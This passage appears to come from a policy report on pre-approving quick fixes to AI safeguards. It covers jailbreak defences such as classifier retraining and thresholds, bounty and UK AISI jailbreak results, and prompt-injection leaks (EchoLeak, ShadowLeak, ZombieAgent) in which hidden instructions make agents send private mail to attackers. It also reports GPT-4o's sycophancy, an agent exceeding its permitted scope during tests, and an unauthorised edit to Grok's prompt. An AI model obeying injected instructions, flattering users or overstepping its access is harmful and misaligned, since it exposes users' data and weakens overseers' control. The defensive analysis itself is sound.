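3. Its side effects have a known limit. Either reviewers have measured the worst it does to harmless use, or it can only affect one feature.
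4. Staff can undo it quickly, and users can live without whatever they lose in the meantime.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards can perform worse as attackers learn new ways around them, so evidence from January that a fix works may be misleading by June. Developers can collect fresh examples of attacks without waiting for reports. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by trial and error, that looks for ways to exploit the agent in OpenAI's web browser so that the company can patch vulnerabilities before real attackers use them.

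Side effects can also add up. The Forum notes that safeguards that work on their own can have new weaknesses when combined. If reviewers approve both a stricter classifier and a switch to a weaker model, they should test them together, because the staff on duty may well use both.

### A narrow jailbreak

Suppose that a classifier blocks any request scoring 0.80 or more, and reviewers have allowed staff to lower the threshold as far as 0.65 (the numbers are invented). A researcher reports a jailbreak that unlocks one harmful behaviour and scored 0.72, so lowering the threshold to 0.65 will stop it. Reviewers already know how many harmless requests score between 0.65 and 0.80, and staff can restore the old threshold at any time, so all four conditions hold.

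If the attacker had written the request in a cipher and the classifier had scored it at 0.05, no permitted setting would help, because a threshold low enough to catch it would block nearly everything. The staff on duty can look up the score to tell which case they have, so this is an easy condition to write into an approval. They should run the attack several times with small changes in wording, since a version that scores 0.60 would still get through.

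Retraining the classifier might stop the cipher, but it fails the third condition because nobody can measure the new classifier's side effects in advance. Narrow jailbreaks are also hard to recognise. A report may show one harmful answer when the same technique would produce fifty others, so staff have to try the technique on other subjects before they treat the jailbreak as narrow.

### Data leaking through a link or tool

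Data leaks through web addresses are the strongest of the four candidates for advance clearance. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* that he had already seen such leaks in a dozen products. An attacker's hidden instructions make the assistant look up private data and add it to the end of a web address. Opening that address sends the data to the attacker's server. Staff can confirm a report by setting up their own server and checking whether the data arrives.

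The developer can then stop the assistant from displaying links and images that point to outside addresses, or disconnect the tool that the attacker used. Either fix works however the attacker phrases the instructions, as long as the data has no other way out, whereas a classifier has to recognise each new wording. The side effects are limited to the disabled feature, so people lose links, or the assistant can no longer search their calendar. The developer can restore the feature with one change, but nobody can recover data that has already leaked.

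EchoLeak shows why such a fix should be temporary. Microsoft's engineers found further vulnerabilities in May, which would have been a problem for anyone who treated the first fix as complete. An advance approval could have covered switching off the feature while the engineers looked for the rest.

### An update that flatters users

Sometimes a new version of a model praises bad ideas and agrees with whatever the user says. The obvious fix is to roll back to the earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Rolling back meets most of the conditions. The developer knows how the earlier version behaves because it has already served the same users. The developer can also release the newer version again after repairing it. Before rolling back, the developer must check that doing so won't bring back a security flaw that the update had closed.

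The weak point in approving a rollback in advance is recognizing when an update has made a model more flattering. One flattering answer proves very little, because the old version probably gave some too, so the developer has to put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. If the old version endorsed a plainly bad plan in 10 of 200 test conversations and the new one does so in 60, the update is the likely cause. A developer could approve a rollback in advance, but a measured difference like this should trigger it, with users' complaints as the reason to run the test. If the old version is nearly as bad, a rollback won't solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this by including the option to withdraw several versions at once when it is unclear whether going back one would be enough.

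### An agent outside its permitted scope

An AI agent can use tools and take many steps without asking a person. It might connect to a machine without permission, or use a password it found to log in to another account. If the developer has written down what the agent may do and keeps a record of what it does, staff can often confirm a breach from the record alone. If the permission was vague ("fix the server"), they may spend hours arguing about whether there was a breach.

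The fix to approve in advance is containment, which means stopping the agent, cutting its network access and cancelling its passwords. UK AISI did something like this in July 2026 during security tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and that UK AISI stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That hour excludes the time before anyone noticed. A server involved had by then offered attack code on the public internet, though the setup didn't work and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

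A live product is harder to stop than a test. A customer's agent might be halfway through moving a database or paying a set of invoices, and stopping it there could do more damage than letting it finish. Reviewers can limit this risk by approving a full stop only for agents whose work can be safely interrupted. For the others, they could approve tighter permissions, such as requiring a person to agree to each further action. Neither measure makes the model less likely to overstep next time. Retraining it to stay within its scope could change its behaviour in every other task, so that fix needs an ordinary review.

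## Testing whether a fix blocks a whole class of attack

When reviewers approve a fix for a type of failure, they assume that it will stop similar attacks even though it was built from one example. If the fix is a retrained classifier, someone has to test that assumption. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the laboratory experiment that supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave in their dispute with Google.

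### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues did not try to build a perfect defence. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release, so the researchers proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. Staff observe one successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the trick and writes about a thousand similar prompts, spread across many harmful requests.
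3. Engineers retrain the classifier that screens incoming requests, using the observed jailbreak, the imitations and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. They reset the classifier's threshold so that it refuses requests at the same overall rate as before.

The training data for six kinds of jailbreak came to five or six thousand attacks and as many harmless requests. Training on that much data should take hours, so if the method works on current systems, reviewing the fix could easily take longer than building it.

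Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With a thousand imitations of each jailbreak, the rate fell to about 1.3%, even though many of the imitations were poor. The model that wrote them sometimes left out the trick that made the jailbreak work, or turned a dangerous request into a harmless one.

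The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o and on two small open models, from Meta and Mistral. Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier, screened the requests to each model. They used six attack strategies, including putting a request into a cipher and leading the model towards a forbidden subject over several messages. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that was not used to train the defences, such as a different code for the cipher strategy. To measure the harm to ordinary users, they counted how often each defended system refused real ChatGPT conversations.

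Retraining was compared with four other defences. The first filtered out text matching certain patterns, the second added a safety reminder to each prompt, the third trained a much simpler classifier, and the fourth showed the existing classifier the known attacks most similar to each new request.

After one example of each strategy, retraining cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Pattern matching cut the rate more than 15-fold on familiar strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants. A reviewer who tested only the reported strategy would have rated both defences highly.

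### What an attacker has left

Suppose a jailbreak works on half of all tries before the fix. Cutting that rate by a factor of 240 for the original strategy leaves about 0.2%, and cutting it by a factor of 15 for a variant leaves about 3.3%. If each try were independent, an attacker would need about 330 tries with the original strategy for an even chance of success, but only 21 with a variant. After 100 tries, the chance of at least one success would be 19% with the original strategy and 97% with a variant.

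Real tries are not independent, so these figures need the same caution as Anthropic's 99%. But the calculation shows why the smaller factor matters more, since a blocked attacker will turn to variants. A 93.6% reduction, the paper's average for variants, gives much less protection than the percentage suggests.

An average success rate can also hide a strategy that still works. A rate of 1.3% across six strategies could mean that each works 1.3% of the time, or that five never work and the sixth works 7.8% of the time, in which case an attacker can simply use the sixth. Peng and colleagues publish separate results for each strategy, and a reviewer should ask for the same.

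### Keeping refusals at the same rate

Retraining seemed poorly suited to advance approval because nobody can measure a classifier's side effects before it exists. Resetting the threshold partly solves this problem. Reviewers could approve the procedure in January on the condition that the finished classifier refuses no more harmless requests than the old one, and staff could check that condition in March.

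The approval would need both an overall limit on refusals of harmless chats and separate limits for the subjects closest to the attack, where a retrained classifier is most likely to make mistakes. Suppose a test uses 100,000 harmless chats, of which 1,000 are about debugging code. The old classifier refuses 300 chats, three of them about debugging. The new one also refuses 300, but 100 are about debugging. The overall refusal rate is still 0.3%, but the rate for debugging chats has risen from 0.3% to 10%.

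In the experiment, retraining barely raised refusals on ordinary conversations. Peng and colleagues caution that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on conversations like these. Some of the result may therefore come from the classifier learning what ordinary conversations look like, which would not help a developer whose classifier has already been trained on such conversations.

### Why the experiment is now history

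The models are long out of date, and a classifier that protected them in 2024 may not protect a model that can work for hours with tools. The researchers also wrote the variants in advance. A real attacker would adjust after each failed attempt, and might learn enough about the retraining method to exploit it. Peng and colleagues raise that possibility and say it needs more research.

They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. In practice, this may depend on someone reporting the jailbreak and someone else reading the report. Even quick detection may be too late, since the method lets some attacks succeed before it blocks the rest. Peng and colleagues think the method suits cases where each failure does little harm, but may not be adequate alone where a single answer could cause substantial damage. This is a problem for advance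 approval, because developers most want to act quickly on the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's later classifiers

Three of the five Rapid Response authors later helped Anthropic build classifiers that can be trained without waiting for an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic writes rules for what is harmful and what is permitted, generates training examples from them, and can update them when a new threat appears. The classifier is still trained on examples of attacks, but the rules define a class by its subject rather than by the attacker's trick.

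The original system judged requests and answers separately, and testers found ways to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads each answer together with the request. A probe that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the version described in 2025.

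To measure that refusal rate, Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic for a month in a "shadow deployment", which recorded what the classifier would have blocked without blocking anything. A busy service could learn a good deal in just an hour. At ten million requests a day, a classifier that flags 0.05% of them would flag about 200 in an hour, and staff could read them all.

Anthropic then paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks. They spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a way to get answers to all eight that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One attack met that standard on at least six of the questions, which Cunningham and colleagues count as a high-risk vulnerability.

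This is a strong result, but "no universal jailbreak" depends on requiring all eight answers. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition, the one serious attack would arguably count.

The improvement over the previous generation is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would expect to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still find one or none by chance about one time in nine.

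### A jailbreak in six hours

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a public account of the model's safety tests, reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes similar failures in the next generation.

| | Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
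|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Testers | Paid participants in a bounty programme | UK AISI | UK AISI |
| Effort | About 1,736 hours in total | Six hours for the successful attack | Often a few hours for each jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreak | None that answered all eight questions | Yes, on every malicious request OpenAI supplied | Yes, in every round of testing |
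| Company that published the result | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The absence of a universal jailbreak in January may reflect who was looking as much as the strength of the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme had already found universal jailbreaks in the version just before the final one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The think tank CNAS therefore oversimplifies in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) when it compares the January and April results and describes defenders as ahead until stronger automated attacks appeared in February.

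The subjects also differ in how precise a classifier has to be. OpenAI lets people use its models to find vulnerabilities in code, because defenders need to, but tries to stop them from using the same knowledge to build advanced attacks. A classifier has to distinguish between these uses, while it can block requests about nerve agents much more broadly. In OpenAI's own tests, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, though the two sets of cases may not be equally hard.

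For GPT-5.6, UK AISI's testers could also read the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers would not have this information, so they would probably need longer than a few hours. But they can take months, and there are more of them.

These differences make it impossible to say which company's safeguards are better. But the OpenAI results deserve more weight in decisions about advance approval. They come from expert attackers who could respond to each new fix, as a developer should expect after a report, and OpenAI had little to gain from publishing them.

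### Blocking an attack and blocking its class

OpenAI's July card describes a fix that worked on one attack. The company used automated searches to find a universal jailbreak. In tests with the safeguards on, the jailbreak completed 10% of hacking tasks at first and none after OpenAI added further mitigations.

OpenAI also reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. A fall from 10% to zero is therefore good evidence that OpenAI stopped the attack it had found, but weak evidence that it stopped similar ones.

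OpenAI made several changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because OpenAI supplied a wrongly configured one. OpenAI says its launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a separate set of outside tests. This result is useful, but it covers only attacks OpenAI already had.

Blocking one class of attack leaves the others open, so the steady discovery of new universal jailbreaks does not by itself contradict Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A developer might respond very well to every report and still have a model that experts can break in an afternoon.

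Fixes can still slow attackers down. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) said the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours, about the same ratio. Every system tested was still jailbroken. A seven-hour effort would deter many casual attackers, but a temporary mitigation that has to last several days cannot rely on an expert giving up.

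### ShadowLeak and its sequel

Data leaks seemed the best candidates for advance approval because a developer can close the route the data takes. OpenAI's experience with one such leak shows that the developer must identify that route carefully.

In 2025 the security firm Radware found a prompt injection that it called *ShadowLeak*. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the agent send private information from the inbox to the attacker. The victim did not have to click on anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer showed no sign of the theft.

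According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the flaw on 18 June and OpenAI patched it in early August. OpenAI's mitigations blocked the attack, but according to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, Radware then found a way round them "with modest effort".

Radware (2026) announced the new version, ZombieAgent, in January. By then, ChatGPT was restricted from adding parameters, the pieces of text that can carry data inside a web address. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that ZombieAgent got past this restriction. The attack could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so the leak would continue in later conversations without another email. OpenAI patched the vulnerability in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent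 Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

Radware sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in dramatic findings, but OpenAI confirmed and fixed the original flaw. The first fix seems to have restricted one way of sending data out but left the agent able to read private mail and contact outside servers. Disconnecting Gmail whenever the agent could browse the web would probably have stopped both attacks, but it would also have removed something customers wanted, which is presumably why OpenAI chose a narrower fix.

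If reviewers had approved the narrow repair in advance as a fix for "data leaks through web addresses", staff could have followed the approval exactly and closed the case in August while a related leak was still open.

### What "known class" can mean

For leaks and misused tools, reviewers can define a class of attack by something that every attack in it needs, such as a connection to an outside server. A fix that removes the connection also blocks attacks of this kind that nobody has thought of yet. Reviewers then mainly need to look for other connections, and to look again whenever the product gains a feature. For example, the ZombieAgent attack used the product's memory to persist, which a review of web addresses alone could have missed.

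Jailbreaks rarely have a single requirement that a developer can remove, apart from access to the model itself. A classifier trained on one cipher may miss another, so grouping attacks as "cipher attacks" does not show that one fix will block them all. A known class of jailbreaks can therefore only mean a set of attacks and variants on which reviewers have measured how well a particular method of building fixes works.

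A developer could use its old reports to test whether a fix blocks a whole class of attack. For each past jailbreak, engineers would retrain a classifier as though they had seen only the first example, then test it on variants that people found later. In a hypothetical test of twelve jailbreaks, the retrained classifiers might block at least 95% of the later variants in nine cases. Retraining would then be a promising response to the next report, with perhaps a one in four chance of missing that threshold and no way to tell beforehand whether it would.

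The finished classifier would therefore still need a test after the report. Someone other than the engineers who built the training set should write the variants, preferably using a different model, or the test may only show that the classifier recognises its own training data. A skilled tester should then attack the classifier, changing tactics after each failure. If the tester finds nothing in four hours, the developer knows only that the fix withstood that person for four hours. A longer test might still find a successful attack, since UK AISI needed six hours to find one against GPT-5.5.

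Reviewers can settle the training procedure, the limits on refusals and the choice of testers before any report arrives. They can also have staff check that the testers receive the version that users will get, which would have avoided the problem with GPT-5.5. Approval for the class should lapse when a variant of the attack gets past the fix, because the evidence for approval no longer covers the attacks the developer faces.

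## What goes wrong when review is shortened

AI developers have published little about fixes they released too quickly, so the best-documented failures come from ordinary software. The closest parallel to advance approval is an update the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. CrowdStrike had tested that type of update in March and relied on that result when it released the July update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the July update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

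### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor, which watches each computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on new sensor code, then releases it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The sensor also receives rules for spotting new kinds of attack, which CrowdStrike releases faster because attackers change their methods quickly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that an automated validator checked each new rule before release, but the company did not roll the rules out in stages.

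Engineers write each rule by filling in a template. On 5 March CrowdStrike stress-tested a new template, approved it for use and released the first rule based on it. Three more rules followed in April and worked as expected. On 19 July the company released two more, relying on the March test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

The template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Engineers had put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the last field of the earlier rules, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. One of the July rules required a specific match in that field, so the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator missed the problem because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

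CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, on 29 July, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists several missing checks. Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values when engineers built the sensor, or stopped the sensor from reading past the end of its list. The automated tests also had a wildcard in the last field. Loading the new rules on one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the mistake. CrowdStrike has since added these checks and now tests every new rule, even if its template has already passed. It also releases rules in stages,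 pausing to collect data before each wider release, and lets customers choose when and where to accept them.

The four earlier successes did not test the 21st field, because none of those rules used it. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a classifier if staff are allowed to lower its threshold from 0.80 to as low as 0.65. If they have lowered it to 0.78 four times without trouble, they still know very little about how it performs at 0.65. Even if reviewers tested 0.65 before signing the approval, staff should run a quick test of each fix.

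The July rules were also a routine update, not an emergency fix. They were meant to gather information about possible new attack methods, so another day of testing would have done CrowdStrike very little harm.

### Cloudflare's firewall change

Cloudflare had a much better reason to hurry in December 2025. The company carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its firewall blocks malicious requests. Researchers had just disclosed a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and the company wanted to raise the limit to one megabyte to protect as many React users as possible.

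Engineers released that change gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They did this through a different system, which sends a setting to every server within seconds.

The setting triggered an old bug on some of Cloudflare's servers, and many websites began to return errors. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for roughly 28% of the web traffic it serves. Automated alerts went off within three minutes, but engineers did not reverse the change until 09:11, 24 minutes after it was made.

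The engineers had followed a standard procedure for switching off rules. It had worked several times before but, as with CrowdStrike, only on the cases people had tried. Nobody had used it on this type of rule, which makes the firewall run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced.

The outage was caused by a change made to support the protection against the React flaw, not by the protection itself. The supporting change skipped the gradual rollout because it seemed harmless. An advance approval that covers only the main fix could leave the same gap. For example, if engineers need to switch off a monitoring tool before they can install a stricter classifier, switching off the tool needs its own check.

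Cloudflare already knew that its fast route for settings was dangerous. On 18 November, an automatic update to its bot classifier had disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes. The company had started building a gradual rollout for settings but had not finished it by December. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan after the two outages, Cloudflare conceded that near-instant changes to the whole network are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

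By May 2026 Cloudflare had built the missing system, which it calls Snapstone (Cloudflare, 2026). Snapstone releases settings gradually, monitors for errors and automatically reverses bad changes. If a server can't read new data, it now keeps using the last version that worked. If it has no working version, Cloudflare decides for each product whether to let traffic through or block it, and the bot classifier would let traffic through. An AI developer should be more reluctant to do that, because a fix that breaks a classifier and lets requests through unchecked removes the safeguard it was meant to strengthen. For the most dangerous subjects, refusing requests until the classifier works again would usually be safer.

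Cloudflare's own security controls also slowed the repairs in both outages, because they kept engineers out of the tools they needed. The company has since added backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill in April 2026. A developer that counts on undoing a bad fix within minutes should rehearse using backup access too.

Safer release systems can cause new failures. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, which it traced to a change made under the same safety programme (Cloudflare, 2026). Engineers were trying to replace a risky manual task with an automated one.

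### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI reviewed the update it released in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but the review failed. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

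OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. Most of the company's pre-release tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the test results and the user trial.

The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this probably weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. The same preference also made the trial with real users a poor safeguard, because OpenAI judged the new version partly by how much people liked it.

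The response took several days:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The prompt change was the kind of temporary mitigation that a developer might approve in advance. It took effect quickly and removed much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the original prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Willison quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed that prompt for unintended effects, while the company's later account focuses on training. If both the prompt and the training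 contributed, a new prompt could have fixed only part of the problem.

An extra week of the same review would not have caught the sycophancy, because none of OpenAI's formal tests measured it. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy test and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when other results look good. Shortening a review therefore does the most damage when it removes the only test that would have found the fault, though some of the tests it removes would have found nothing.

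### The change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee avoided review altogether and changed the system prompt that the company's chatbot, Grok, used when replying to people on X. The new text directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a photograph from a dog show. Newsday (2025) reported that the replies seemed to have stopped by the next day, and xAI published an explanation nearly two days after the change.

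In the statement, which VentureBeat reprints, xAI described the change as unauthorised and admitted that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. It did not name the person or explain how they did it. Three months earlier, according to an xAI co-founder, another employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could check them. It also promised controls to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to watch day and night for bad answers that its automated systems missed. In July, however, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing old code that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts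 by users. Controls on prompt edits would not necessarily have prevented that, but the failure lasted 16 hours even though xAI had promised constant monitoring (Ticong, 2025, *Grok's Meltdown*).

The May change wasn't a safety fix, and xAI's account is the only evidence of how it happened. But the case is relevant to advance approval because editing a prompt is one of the quickest fixes available. If staff may make certain edits without asking, the release system should reject all others, because a written rule did not stop the employee at xAI.

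### How often fixes are wrong

These failures became famous because they were unusually large or strange. To judge the usual risk, a developer needs to know how often an ordinary fix goes wrong.

The best figures for security fixes come from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) by Frank Li and Vern Paxson. They collected more than 4,000 fixes from 682 open-source projects and estimated that about 7% of security fixes failed to fix the vulnerability completely and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. Some fixes may have done both, so between 7% and 12% were faulty.

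In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) found higher rates in large operating systems, including Linux and a commercial one. About 15% to 24% of the fixes they sampled for bugs in released versions were wrong. The sample covered bugs of all kinds, and the software was unusually complicated. Developers who had never worked on the files they were changing wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, which is a good reason to name, in advance, reviewers who know the system well.

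Other estimates are lower. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a post on a software developer's blog, quotes the software researcher Capers Jones as saying that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising to more than 20% in some very complex and badly structured programs. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. Because this is a share of bugs rather than of fixes, it isn't the probability that a new fix will be bad.

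The studies are old, and none covers AI safeguards. They also mix fixes that had careful review with fixes that had very little, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much riskier a hurried fix is. A developer could use its own records to compare how often its emergency and ordinary fixes needed a second fix. That comparison would still be imperfect, because emergencies tend to involve harder problems.

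### Whether outside approval prevents failures

Review by people outside the engineering team might do less good than it seems. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on surveys by DORA, a research programme on how companies build and release software. It reports that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. The share of their changes that failed was no lower than on other teams.

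The authors go too far when they conclude that such approval is worse than having no approval process at all. Their respondents described their own teams' practices and performance, and nobody assigned outside boards to teams at random. A company may set up a board because its software is fragile or because it has had a serious outage. Its teams might then have an average failure rate with the board and a much higher one without it. Such a survey can show that boards and slow delivery tend to go together, but not what would happen if a particular company abolished its board.

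Counting failures also ignores their severity. CrowdStrike's July update would count as one failed change, the same as an update that broke a single button. A board that prevented one disaster every ten years would barely affect the failure rate, though it might be well worth having.

The survey is still a reason for a developer to ask what its committee catches. Teams that relied on review by colleagues did well, so the finding is no argument against having a second engineer read or test a fix. If a fix waits days for a meeting at which nobody runs a test, removing the meeting may add very little risk, but cutting the tests could add more.

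### Weighing the delay against the risk

A developer can compare the two risks with a simple inequality. Shortening review pays if

r × D > (p₁ − p₀) × L

Here r is the harm done each day the flaw stays open, D is the number of days saved, and L is the harm a bad fix does. The chance of releasing a bad fix is p₀ after a full review and p₁ after a shortened one. The left side is the harm avoided by releasing sooner, and the right side is the extra harm expected from bad fixes.

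Suppose that the flaw does 2 units of harm a day and that a shorter review saves 4 days, which prevents 8 units of harm. Suppose also that the shorter review raises the chance of a bad fix from 5% to 15%, an increase of 10 percentage points. If a bad fix does 50 units of harm, the shorter review adds 5 units of expected harm, so it is the better choice. If a bad fix does 200 units of harm, the shorter review adds 20 units and is the worse choice. The two reviews are equally good when a bad fix does 80 units of harm.

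All these numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them, but the developer can still use the break-even point. Engineers can often tell whether a bad fix would do much more than 80 units of harm, even when they can't tell whether it would do 50 or 60.

The days saved matter as much as the danger of the flaw. If an ordinary review takes only one day, the gain in this example falls from 8 to 2, and even the milder bad fix is no longer worth risking. Rushing CrowdStrike's routine update gained almost nothing, while a mistake could crash millions of computers, so almost no added risk was justified. Cloudflare had much to gain by protecting customers from the React flaw quickly, but little by switching off its testing tool everywhere within seconds. A developer should therefore apply the inequality to each change separately, even when several belong to the same emergency.

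Estimates of r are likely to be the least reliable. A developer rarely knows whether anyone else has found the same jailbreak, so r could be high before there is any evidence of misuse.

Bad fixes also differ in how much harm they do. An incomplete fix may leave users about as exposed as before, and they may take more risks because they believe they are safe, as some OpenStack operators did in 2012. A fix that blocks harmless requests keeps users from doing their work until someone reverses it. Withdrawing a classifier may end the damage within minutes, whereas CrowdStrike's customers needed days to recover. The ability to undo a fix matters so much because it lowers L without lengthening the review.

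### Releasing to 5% of traffic first

Another way to lower L is to release the fix to a small share of traffic and widen the release only if nothing breaks. Suppose a bad fix would do 200 units of harm if all traffic received it. If 5% of traffic receives it and engineers withdraw it in time, it does about 10. The other 95% has no protection during the trial, so a one-day trial allows 1.9 units of harm from continued exposure (0.95 × 2).

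The table compares four ways to release the fix, using the earlier numbers. Time is counted from the day engineers finish the fix, and the trial is assumed to expose every fault.

| Route | Harm from the open flaw | Expected harm from a bad fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, then everyone | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Short review, then everyone | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Full review, then 5% for a day | 9.9 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
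| Short review, then 5% for a day | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

With these numbers, a short review is the worst choice without a trial and the best choice with one. The trial replaces some of the work that reviewers would have done. (The totals leave out the time that engineers need to repair a fix they have withdrawn. If this takes three days, it adds 0.9 units to each short-review route and 0.3 to each full-review route.)

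The result depends heavily on how many bad fixes the trial catches. If it catches only half, a bad fix does an average of 105 units of harm, because half the time it still reaches everyone. The total then rises from 3.4 to about 17.7 for a short review with a trial, and to about 15.2 for a full review with a trial, so the full review is again the better choice. In this example, the shorter review is better only if the trial catches more than about 63% of bad fixes.

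A trial like this would almost certainly have caught CrowdStrike's mistake, because crashed computers are easy to notice. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update did not reveal the sycophancy because the people in it liked the answers. Before a trial of an AI safeguard, the developer therefore has to decide what would count as a failure and make sure the trial can measure it.

Some failures appear quickly. If a service handles ten million requests a day, 5% of an hour's traffic is about 20,800 requests. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them would block about 10, and one that wrongly blocks 0.5% would block about 104. Staff could see the difference within the hour, so they would not need to leave most traffic exposed for a day. They would learn much less about rare subjects. If one request in 10,000 concerns vaccine research, the same sample would contain about two such requests, and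 a classifier that refused all of them might go unnoticed. Reviewers need a prepared set of harmless questions for subjects like that.

The harm from continued exposure may also be greater than the table indicates. If the developer chooses the 5% of traffic at random for each request, an attacker whom the new classifier blocks can try again and will probably reach the old one. Choosing by account is better, though an attacker can open another account. A fix with 5% coverage gives almost no protection against a persistent attacker, so the developer should count the flaw as fully open until the wider release.

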